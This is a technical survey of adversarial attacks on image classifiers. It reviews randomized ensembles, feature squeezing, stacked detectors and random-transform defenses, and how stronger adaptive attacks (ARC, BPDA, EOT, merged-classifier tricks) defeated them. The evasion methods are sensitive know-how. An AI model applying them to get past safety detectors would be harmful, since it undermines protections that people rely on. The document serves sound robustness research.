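The theorem covers only two classes and an attacker who does not randomize. It also assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for every input altered, and the result depends heavily on this penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the pair uses its first member 80% of the time. Altering an image to fool only the second member gains the attacker 0.2 on average but incurs a penalty of 0.3, so the attacker leaves the image alone. Weaknesses that only the second member has therefore do not hurt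 the defender. Without the penalty, the attacker would exploit them on every image where the first member was safe. Pinot and colleagues justify the penalty by the attacker's limited number of queries and the risk of detection, which is reasonable for some systems, but an attacker with a copy of the model faces almost no penalty. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the improvement.

They then built such a pair. The first model was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from adversarial examples made against it during training. The second learned from adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, under attacks that could change each color value by at most about 8/255, the pair classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained model.

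### How a standard attack overstated the gain

Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this gain came from a weak attack. The standard method for attacking one model takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. Pinot and colleagues adapted it to the pair by using the average of the two models' errors, weighted by the probability of choosing each model. The attack is adaptive in that it uses full knowledge of the defense, but for linear classifiers it amounts to attacking a blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

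Suppose an input sits at 0 on a line, and an ensemble picks one of two classifiers at random. One classifier is right as long as the input stays above −1, and the other as long as it stays below 1. Moving the input to 1.5 fools the second classifier and so beats the ensemble half the time. But at 0 the gradients of the two classifiers' losses cancel, so an attack that follows their average doesn't move, and the ensemble looks secure. The averaged attack can also fail when the gradients don't cancel. If the two boundaries lie at right angles, each one unit away, and the attacker may move 1.2 units, the averaged attack goes diagonally and covers only 0.85 units toward each boundary. It fools neither classifier, although moving straight toward either boundary would fool that classifier. The diagonal is the right direction against a stack in which every detector can reject the input, but against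 a random draw the attacker gains by fooling even one classifier.

Searching more thoroughly doesn't help an attack that optimizes the wrong target. Random restarts usually strengthen an attack, but the pair's robust accuracy against the averaged attack was 62.95% with ten restarts and 61.10% without them.

Simple arithmetic would also have shown that the standard attack overestimated the pair's robust accuracy. With small ResNet-20 networks, the pair used its first model about 90% of the time, and that model alone classified 45.66% of images correctly under attack. If an attacker targeted only the first model and the second was always right, the pair's robust accuracy would be at most $0.9 \times 45.66 + 0.1 \times 100$, or about 51%. The standard attack gave 61.10%.

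Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble draws most often. For each member, it estimates the nearest boundary and adjusts the current change to the input just enough to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble as a whole does no better. They proved that, against linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a successful change whenever one exists, but not that it finds the best one.

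They then measured the robust accuracy of pairs built by Pinot and colleagues' method. The limit on the change to any one value was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs:

| Dataset and network | Single adversarially trained model | Randomized pair, standard attack | Randomized pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
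| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the pair looks much better than the single model under the standard attack but is 3 to 6 points worse under ARC. Among the odds tested for the draw, the best policy was always to use the first model.

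Another of their experiments comes close to the case of fully broken members. It used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was right on about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others, but on none of those made against itself. Under the lower bound, such a trio could have a robust accuracy of up to 66.7%. Its measured robust accuracy was 43.36% under the standard attack, about as good as a single adversarially trained model, but 14.88% under ARC. On average, a single change made by ARC left about 2.6 of the three networks wrong. A majority vote would also have done badly, because at least two networks can have been right on at most 22% of the altered images. The 87% figure was misleading because it came from changes aimed at one network, which do not have to fool the others, whereas ARC looks for changes that fool several.

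Even ARC may be too weak. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) argue in *Lattice Climber Attack* that a sound attack on a randomized ensemble should have two properties they call effectiveness and maximality, and that no earlier attack has both. The figures in the last column are therefore upper limits.

### When a fixed rule can replace the random draw

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any randomized two-class classifier, such as one that decides whether an input is harmful, there is a deterministic classifier that does at least as well.

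The reason is easiest to see with three detectors and a random draw that picks each with equal probability. Three fixed rules flag an input if, respectively, at least one, at least two, or all three detectors flag it. If an attacker's best change to a harmful input gets it past two of the detectors, the random draw misses it two times in three. The first fixed rule catches it and the other two miss it, so the rules also miss it two times in three on average. The same holds for harmless inputs that an attacker tries to get flagged. The risk of the random draw is therefore exactly the average of the three rules' risks, so the best rule is at least as good as the draw. Which rule is best depends on the detectors, and the designer still has to find it.

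Voting can also replace randomness within a single classifier. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proved that a majority vote over enough copies of a randomized classifier with their random choices fixed in advance has an adversarial loss close to the original's. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the adversary has.

With three or more classes, a randomized classifier can have an advantage over a fixed one. For example, an attacker might be able to alter any two of three images (a cat, a dog and a fox) into the same blurry picture, with a different blurry picture for each pair. A fixed classifier has to give each blurry picture one label, so the attacker can always fool it on at least two of the three images. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is wrong half the time on each image, so its risk is 50% instead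 of at least 67%. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study when such conflicts make randomization worthwhile.

Random noise gives a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't depend on combining defenses. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to the input before a single model classifies it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the change barely alters the distribution of noisy images. They proved that if the probabilities of the answers differ by at most $\epsilon$ between nearby inputs, an attack adds at most $\epsilon$ to the error rate. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an L2 distortion of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is about 0.38. On CIFAR-10, their models had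 a guaranteed accuracy of up to 45% against any attack within that distortion.

### Which weak learners can be boosted

The strongest theoretical argument for building a strong defense from weak ones comes from boosting. In ordinary machine learning, boosting turns classifiers that are slightly better than chance into a highly accurate one, by training each new member on the cases that earlier members got wrong. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, asked whether the same could work for robustness, for example by turning a method that is robust on 10% of inputs into one that is robust on 90%. They proved that it can, if the method is what they call a barely robust learner. For a system that has to withstand changes up to some distortion $\gamma$, this means:

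- The method is a training procedure that the designer can run again on new data. It has to work on every distribution of inputs for which the correct label never changes within distance $\gamma$.
- On at least a share $\beta$ of inputs, the resulting classifier gives the same answer everywhere within $2\gamma$, twice the distance that the final system has to withstand.
- The classifier makes very few mistakes on unaltered inputs. For a final adversarial risk of $\varepsilon$, its ordinary error rate can be at most $\beta\varepsilon/2$.

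The learner only has to meet these conditions with high probability, and the number of rounds needed is $\ln(2/\varepsilon)/\beta$. Going from 10% to 90% robust therefore takes 30 rounds, each with an ordinary error rate of at most 0.5%.

The first classifier is robust on 10% of inputs. The procedure then collects inputs on which the first classifier is not robust and trains a second classifier on those, which is robust on at least 10% of them, and so on. After 30 rounds, only $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, of inputs remain uncovered. The finished system tries the classifiers in order. Each one answers only if it gives the same label to every input within $\gamma$ of the one it received, since any of these could be the original. Otherwise, it passes the input to the next classifier.

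The classifiers need to be constant over twice the attacker's distance so that they still answer after an attack. Suppose a classifier is constant within $2\gamma$ of an image, and an attacker moves that image by up to $\gamma$. Every possible original lies within $\gamma$ of the altered image, and so within $2\gamma$ of the real original. The classifier gives them all the same label, so it answers. A classifier that is not robust on the image rarely causes an error, because it either passes the image on or gives the label it would have given to the unaltered image, which is nearly always right. For a neural network, though, checking every possible original amounts to proving robustness for each input, and the number of rounds does not include that computation.

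Blum and colleagues also proved that a weaker condition is not enough. They constructed a problem in which a learner is robust at distance $\gamma$ on half of all inputs and makes no ordinary mistakes, yet no learner can bring the adversarial risk below 50%. If the share at distance $\gamma$ is above one half, older boosting methods work, because more than half of the ensemble's members can then be right on each input. But the learner has to stay above one half on every distribution, including one made up of the hardest images. The best published models at the time had a robust accuracy of about 66% on CIFAR-10, but a score on ordinary test images is not enough to establish that.

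A detector fails these conditions if an attacker can beat it on every image with a change smaller than $\gamma$. In that case $\beta$ is zero, and no number of rounds is enough. This can happen even when the detector helps a little. Suppose it raises the distortion an attacker needs from 1.0 to 1.2 on every image, but the designer wants a system that withstands 1.5. The detector is not robust on any image at that distance, so boosting has nothing to amplify. The theorem requires a learner that is fully robust on a few inputs, and a small improvement on all of them does not meet that requirement.

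Ten detectors that are each robust on 10% of images may not combine well, because if they are all robust on the same 10%, the other 90% remain exposed. Boosting avoids this by training each new member on the inputs that the earlier ones left uncovered, but the designer of a stack usually has to choose from existing detectors.

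## The 2017 experiments on squeezers, specialists and detectors

Warren He and colleagues tested three combinations of existing defenses against a white-box, adaptive attacker. In two of them, feature squeezing and an ensemble of specialist classifiers called specialists+1, researchers had chosen the components to cover one another's weaknesses. The third combined three detectors that were not designed to work together.

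For each dataset, the group drew 100 test images at random, removed those the classifier misclassified, and attacked the rest with the Carlini-Wagner optimization method. The attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so success rates could not distinguish strong defenses from weak ones. The group instead compared the average L2 distortion needed to beat each defense. If beating the best component takes an average distortion of 1.0 and beating the combination takes 1.1, combining raised the required distortion by 10%.

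### How feature squeezing detects an attack

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposes a defense based on the idea that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers hide their changes in the extra detail. A "squeezer" removes some of that extra detail.

The first squeezer reduces color depth to $b$ bits per value by rounding each value to the nearest of $2^b$ evenly spaced levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, and both 0.40 and 0.42 round to 0.43, so an attacker's change from one to the other disappears. With 1 bit, this is the black-or-white rounding described earlier. The second squeezer, median smoothing, is the median step from the same example, with an adjustable window size.

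Xu and his coauthors expected two squeezers to complement each other, with rounding erasing small changes to many pixels and smoothing erasing large changes to a few. Their tests on MNIST support this for static attacks, which aren't designed to defeat the squeezers. One version of the Carlini-Wagner attack spreads small changes over the image, and 1-bit rounding raised the classifier's accuracy on its output from 0% to 100%. Another version changes a few pixels a lot. Rounding left accuracy at 0% against that version, while 3×3 smoothing raised it to 67% or 59%, depending on the target label.

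The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed copy. Each copy's L1 score is the sum of the absolute differences between its predicted probabilities and the original's, and can range from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives the original 90% for "7" and 10% for "3", and gives the squeezed copy 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector rejects the image if the highest score among the copies exceeds a threshold, so a high score from either squeezer is enough.

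Against eleven static attacks, the published version caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. It wrongly flagged 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33% of legitimate images. An earlier short note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), used only smoothing and had a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, though it flagged a fifth of the legitimate CIFAR-10 images. Xu, Evans and Qi left out adaptive attackers in the note and guessed that adapting to the detector would be hard.

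### The adaptive attack on the squeezers

Smoothing was easy to attack, because the optimizer can treat the filter as one more layer of the network. Rounding is harder to attack, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the optimizer has no direction to follow. He and colleagues ran the optimizer on a copy of the classifier without the rounding step, and kept a candidate image only if it also fooled the version with rounding. They repeated the search from several random starting points. They attacked the full detector the same way, keeping only images whose L1 score stayed under 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu's group on MNIST at the time.

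| Defense | MNIST, average distortion | CIFAR-10, average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Color-depth reduction alone (1 bit; 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The attack beat every defense in the table on every image. On MNIST, the combined detector required 23% more distortion than its stronger part and about 3.4 times as much as no defense. Nearly all of the increase over no defense came from rounding to a single bit. The attacker needed a distortion of only 1.69 at 2 bits and 1.43 at 3 bits, which is hardly more than with no defense. Heavier smoothing made the attack easier, lowering the required distortion to 0.612 with a 5×5 window.

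He's group described the MNIST distortions as still very small. That seems generous for a distortion of 4.76, which is equivalent to turning about 90 of an image's 784 pixels from black to mid-gray. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, judged that people begin to notice something wrong with a digit at a distortion of about 3.8. The claim is safer for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601 is equivalent to changing every color value by less than three steps out of 255.

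### Why the CIFAR-10 combination looked weaker than one of its parts

On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 36% less distortion to beat the combined detector than to beat color-depth reduction alone, so at face value, adding a second defense made the first one worse.

In their conference talk, He and colleagues offered an explanation: the attacker does not have to fool the strongest part completely. When color-depth reduction is used alone, the attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the rounded image. The combined detector requires only that the predictions for the plain and rounded images be similar. Suppose the classifier gives the plain image of a cat 54% for "dog" and 46% for "cat", and gives the rounded copy 47% and 53%. The differences add up to a score of 0.14, so the detector accepts the image as a dog even though the classifier would have labeled the rounded copy correctly.

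But this can only explain cases where the top probabilities are close. Probabilities add up to 1, so with a score of $s$ the probability of any one label can differ by at most $s/2$ between the two copies. The successful CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, which allows a difference of 0.084. At that score, if the plain image gets its wrong label with more than 58.4% probability, the rounded copy gets the same label with more than 50%, so the image also fools a classifier defended only by color-depth reduction. If most of the images were like that, a perfect search against color-depth reduction would have needed no more than about 0.601 on average, and the figure of 0.945 would mostly reflect an imperfect search.

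In their June 2017 preprint, He and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to work in general, because it relies on the optimizer happening to find images that remain adversarial after rounding. The appendix describes a second attack on 1-bit MNIST that needed an average distortion of 7.49, compared with 3.86 for the first. Two reasonable attacks on the same defense can therefore give results that differ by about a factor of two.

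Better methods appeared within a year. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) attacked five image transformations on ImageNet, including color-depth reduction. Against color-depth reduction, the attack rounds the image but ignores the rounding when calculating which way to change the pixels. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0% even against the strongest of the five transformations, with no more distortion than the smallest amount its designers had tested. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) ignored the rounding in the same way when computing a score that estimates how much an attacker must change an image, and found that 3-bit color reduction did not noticeably raise the score.

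The most likely explanation is that 3-bit color reduction does little for color photographs and that the combination was not weaker than one of its parts. The 0.601 is also only an upper limit, so this experiment cannot show how much, if anything, the combined detector adds on CIFAR-10.

### The reply from the inventors of feature squeezing

In the published version of their paper, Xu and colleagues made three points in response to the attack, using attack code that He had shared with them.

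They first noted that He's group had attacked an older configuration. The published MNIST detector has a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than 0.3076, and protects a different classifier. Against it, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, 44% when the target was the next digit, and 24% when the target was the least likely digit. The correction is fair, but a detector that misses two thirds of attacks when any wrong label will do is still weak. They also kept the attack's other settings, so an attacker who tuned the search to the stricter threshold might do better.

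The more serious objection from Xu and his coauthors was that He's attack could change any pixel by any amount, and many of the resulting digits look plainly tampered with. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, which many papers treat as the maximum for an adversarial example, the attack's success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

The test is not quite fair to the attacker, because it clips images that the attack optimized without a limit on how much each pixel could change. An attacker facing the limit would build it into the search. On MNIST, the conclusion would probably still hold against a better attack. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white, and rounding undoes a change of 0.3 to them. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip, and a digit has few of them. This protection depends on the digits being black and white, so it does not extend to photographs.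 The CIFAR-10 detector rounds to 5 bits, which puts the levels about 8 brightness steps apart, so a change much smaller than 0.3 will move many pixels to another level.

Finally, they proposed making the squeezer unpredictable by drawing the black-or-white cutoff at random around 0.5. This lowered the success rates without a pixel limit from 68%, 44% and 24% to about 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimized against three cutoffs at once raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%, but the changes were even more visible.

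All of these adaptive tests used MNIST, because the group had no version of one CIFAR-10 squeezer that would run inside the attack code. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) attacked the published detectors, using the published models and thresholds, on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attacks did not use the detector. They only required the classifier to be more confident in the wrong label, which takes more distortion.

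On CIFAR-10, when any wrong label counted as success, the Carlini-Wagner attack got past the detector 32% of the time at an average distortion of 0.274, 78% at 0.712 and 96% at 1.416. Another attack succeeded every time without changing any color value by more than 0.07. Attacks on MNIST also succeeded at least 95% of the time, but they changed at least one pixel in a typical image by more than 0.9, so that result does not refute the argument about the 0.3 limit. The reply therefore holds for handwritten digits when the change to each pixel is limited, but not for small color photographs.

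### Specialists+1

The second combination came from Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. They had noticed that adversarial examples made from one class tend to be misclassified into the same few classes. An attacked automobile is usually classified as a truck, a ship or a frog. For each of the ten classes, they split all ten into two sets, one with the classes that account for at least 80% of that class's confusions and the other with the rest. They trained one specialist network only on images from each of the 20 sets, and a generalist on all ten classes, for 21 networks in total.

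Every class belongs to exactly one of the two sets in each split, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all eleven agree on a class, the ensemble averages their probabilities, which usually gives a confident answer. Otherwise it averages all 21 networks, and no class has more than ten votes. If each network is nearly sure of its own answer, the highest average probability is roughly 10/21, or 48%. A system can then reject any image that the ensemble classifies with low confidence.

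The design should make attacks harder, because getting an automobile classified as a truck requires fooling networks that learned different groupings of classes. In Abbasi and Gagné's tests, the ensemble gave most misclassified adversarial examples much lower confidence than a single network did. However, they built those examples against a separate network and relied on transfer, so the test was static. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble also lost confidence in some ordinary images.

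For the adaptive attack, He and colleagues picked a random target class $t$ for each image and added up one misclassification penalty $J$ for each of the eleven networks $F_j$ that can vote for that class:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j\,:\,t \in U_j} J\big(F_j(x'), t\big)$$

Here $U_j$ is the set of classes that network $j$ can name. They kept only images on which the ensemble's confidence exceeded 99.97%, its average on ordinary images. The attack worked on every image (99% according to the slides from the talk), with an average distortion of 3.87. A targeted attack on a single network, with a similar confidence requirement, needed 3.65. The ensemble of 21 networks therefore raised the distortion the attacker needed by 6%.

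People still cite the preprint's very different figures, a distortion of 2.50 and an increase of 81.2%. The preprint measured confidence as the share of networks that agreed, so its attack only had to make every network choose the same wrong label, however unsure each one was. The 81.2% appears to come from a comparison with 1.38, the distortion for an undefended MNIST classifier when any wrong label will do. Reaching a particular wrong label takes more distortion, so that comparison overstates the ensemble's benefit. Carlini and Wagner measured 2.05 for targeted attacks on an undefended MNIST network, which would put the increase nearer 22%, although the networks differ. The published 6% comes from a like-for-like comparison.

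The lower distortion of 2.50 may still matter in practice. In a follow-up, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues recommended rejecting images below 50% confidence, and an image that wins a unanimous vote will often pass that threshold. They also reported that white-box attacks succeeded much less often against the ensemble than against a single network. They argued that the ensemble's members push an attack in different directions when it follows their averaged output. He's attack avoids this problem by deciding in advance which networks it has to fool.

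The specialists exist to catch attacks that target a class the original is often confused with. In 33 of the attacks by He's group, the random target happened to be such a class, and those attacks needed a distortion of only 3.06, well below the average. This also counts against the design. The group did not test the ensemble on CIFAR-10 because its networks were too inaccurate there to be confident even about ordinary images.

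### Three unrelated detectors

For the third combination, on CIFAR-10, the group took three detectors from separate papers:

- The **image detector** (Gong and colleagues) is a second network that learns to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones.
- The **inner-layer detector** (Metzen and colleagues) does the same, but reads the activations inside the classifier instead of the image.
- The **density detector** (Feinman and colleagues) looks at the classifier's last hidden layer and flags an image that lies far from the training images with the same label.

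The system rejects an image if any of the three flags it. To attack everything at once, He and colleagues merged the classifier and the detectors into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". They borrowed the construction from Carlini and Wagner. Let $F(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw score for class $i$, and let $D(x)$ be the highest of the three detector scores, where a score above zero means "adversarial". The merged classifier $G$ keeps the ordinary scores and gives the new class the score

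$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_i F(x)_i$$

In the earlier example, the detector scores are −2, −1 and +0.3. If the best ordinary score is 8, for "cat", then $D$ is 0.3, the extra class scores 10.4, and the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". If the attacker lowers the third detector's score to −0.1, the extra class scores 7.2 and the output is "cat" again. Any image that the merged classifier places in a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the original classifier and evaded all three detectors. The standard attack can run on $G$ unchanged. Multiplying by the best ordinary score keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others, which matters because the attack uses one constant to weigh misclassification against distance.

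The three detectors raised the average distortion of the adversarial examples by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. Changing every color value by one brightness step would produce more distortion than that, so nobody would see the difference.

### How much of the result transfer explains

He and colleagues suspected that the stack added little because adversarial examples transfer between detectors. To check, they built examples against each detector alone and measured how often those examples got past the other two:

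| Built to fool | Gets past image detector | Gets past inner-layer detector | Gets past density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The figures range from 18% to 96%, and the high ones provide little evidence of shared weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner found that the density detector does not work on CIFAR-10, where it rated the adversarial example as more typical than the original photograph in 80% of cases. Nearly anything gets past such a detector, which would explain the 96% and 92%.

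The bottom row is useful for the same reason. Evading a detector that catches almost nothing barely constrains the attacker, so examples built against it should resemble examples built with no detector in mind. They got past the other two detectors 21% and 18% of the time. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's own static test, in which the inner-layer detector missed 19% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

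Against a baseline of about 20%, the rates of 43% and 51% show that the image and inner-layer detectors share some weakness. Designing an example to beat one roughly doubles its chance of beating the other. But around half of those examples still fail, so transfer alone would not have defeated the stack. The attacker also had to search for images that beat both, and these were only slightly farther from the originals. The joint search might have found them even without transfer. The group seems to have reached a similar view, since the preprint presents transfer as the reason the stack was weak and the published paper calls it one possible reason.

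### Ten detectors, one at a time

In the same year, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers, including the three above. They did not combine any of them, but their results show what kind of detectors were available to anyone building a combined defense.

| Detector | Outcome against an attacker who knows it, unless noted |
|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
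| Separate network on the image | MNIST 2.05 to 2.31; CIFAR-10 up less than 5% |
| Separate network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Unusual weight on minor image components | Broken; on MNIST it had relied on border pixels that are always black |
| Classifier limited to the main image components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Cascade of classifiers on inner layers | Failed a static attack; flags 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images |
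| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Failed a static attack; misses a set of 100 adversarial images |
| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST 2.05 to 3.81; no use on CIFAR-10 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10 about five times harder, at 1.1 |
| Blurring the image first | No increase |

The cascade is itself a stack of simple classifiers, and it accepts an image only if all of them do. In its inventors' tests, the first stage caught 80% of an older attack's examples with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from their own stronger attack, that stage caught 62% of such examples on MNIST but also flagged 37% of ordinary images. With the later stages added, the cascade rejected nearly every image.

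The dropout detector did best. It runs an image through the network about 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. The merged-classifier trick failed at first, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner then optimized against many randomly thinned networks at once, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They think the defense is stronger because an image that fools every thinned version of a network has to be as robust as one that transfers to a different network, and such images need about four times the distortion on CIFAR-10.

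He's group left the dropout detector out of their stack of three and used the density detector from the same paper, which does nothing on CIFAR-10. Their stack was therefore effectively a stack of two. It raised the required distortion by 60%, whereas the dropout detector alone raised it about fivefold. Neither study tested adding a comparatively good detector to weak ones.

### How large the gains were

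In their talk, He and colleagues placed the four results on one scale, as +23%, −36%, +6% and +60%. These percentages are not comparable, because the first two compare the combination with its strongest part and the other two compare it with an undefended network. Fooling feature squeezing took 3.4 times as much distortion as fooling an undefended network on MNIST, and 2.8 times as much on CIFAR-10. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the inner-layer detector alone increased the required distortion by 34%, which suggests that the three detectors together required about a fifth more distortion than the best of them. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different baselines.

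In most of these cases, combining defenses increased the distortion an attacker needed by between 5% and 25% over the strongest component. The published paper concludes that combining weak defenses does not *automatically* make a system more robust, which is more careful than the preprint's conclusion that it does not *significantly* do so.

The evidence is also narrow. The experiments tested three combinations, all built from defenses that were then a few months old, and used fewer than 100 images for each measurement. The images were only 28 or 32 pixels on a side. He et al. expected larger images to be easier to attack, as earlier research had found for larger models, but did not test any.

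The distortion needed also varies widely between images. In the examples printed for color-depth reduction on CIFAR-10, it ranges from 0.019 to 0.948. The average describes the distortion needed to attack a given photograph, but an attacker who can choose the photograph can succeed with far less.

Adapting the attack to feature squeezing increases computing time as well as distortion. In Xu's measurements on MNIST, the adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

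## Later attempts to build robustness from many weak parts

Several groups took the 2017 experiments as a sign that He and colleagues had combined too few defenses, or defenses that were too similar. From 2019 on, they built image classifiers from dozens of random transformations, networks deliberately trained in different ways, mixtures of published defenses, and the inner layers of a single network. Most tested against attackers who knew the defense, and most reported large gains. When other researchers repeated the tests with stronger attacks, the gains usually shrank and sometimes disappeared. The original attacks had often failed because they could not get a useful gradient from the combined system.

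### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each color value affects the model's error. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original image. The attack then fails, so the defense looks robust.

Masking has several causes. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which made feature squeezing hard to attack. A randomized defense gives a different gradient each time. A long chain of exponentials and logarithms can produce numbers too large or too small for the computer to store, which ruins the gradient calculation.

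*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes standard ways to attack a defense that includes a step with no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real step to get the classifier's answer but calculates the gradient through a smooth substitute, a technique called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the step changes the image only slightly, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the step changed nothing, as the 2018 attacks on color-depth reduction did. For more complicated steps, the attacker can train a small network to imitate them.

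Against a randomized defense, the attacker makes $n$ random draws, calculates a gradient for each ($g_1$ for the first, $g_2$ for the second, and so on), and follows their average:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the slopes from several random draws. If three draws give a pixel slopes of +2, −1 and +2, the average is +1, so the attack raises that pixel. The noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. Both remedies are approximations, and an attack that uses both can still stall.

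### Random transformations by the dozen

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to combine many individually weak defenses into a strong one. Their system, BaRT, has a pool of 25 image transformations, such as lowering the color precision or adding noise. For each image, it randomly chooses up to ten and applies them in random order, with random settings, before a single network classifies the result. Ten transformations chosen from the 25 can be applied in about 12 trillion sequences, before counting the random settings.

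According to NVIDIA's post *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team could defeat each transformation every time when it was used alone. BaRT applies random sequences of them, so an attacker has to find one change to the image that works after nearly any sequence. On ImageNet, a network with BaRT classified 36% of images correctly under attack with ten transformations and 16% with five. The comparison model, a different network with adversarial training, classified 1.5% correctly. The gain with ten transformations was 24-fold, partly because the baseline was so close to zero. BaRT also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 65%.

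For their adaptive test, the team trained small networks to imitate the transformations, averaged the gradient over up to 40 random draws, and used almost a year of computing time on DGX machines, NVIDIA's multi-GPU servers. They counted this computing time in BaRT's favor, reasoning that a defense need not be unbreakable if breaking it takes too much computation.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner repeated the test three years later. Their *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses a rebuilt version of BaRT, because Raff's group could not release its code. They ran it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per color value. Only the way of calculating the gradient differed between attacks:

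| Gradient calculation | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 smooth ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations, as in the original test | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Pretending that no transformation changes anything | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | – | 26.1% |

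The trained imitations were worse than no imitation, partly because each output pixel of such a network can depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away. Cropping a 224-pixel image can move pixels much farther. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Because up to ten transformations ran in a row, one bad imitation could spoil the gradient for the whole chain. Most of the transformations were smooth enough to need no imitation.

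Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this kind. They used 33 types of transformation, all with exact gradients, and tuned how often and how strongly each one applied. The tuning used Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. This removed the problem of imitation and left only the noise from the random draws. They also designed a new attack to deal with that noise:

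| Attack on the tuned defense | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (limit 8/255) | Accuracy, Imagenette (limit 16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard averaging attack (EOT) | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, did badly because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. If the model is randomized, the mistake may be due to chance, and the model may classify the same altered image correctly on the next try.

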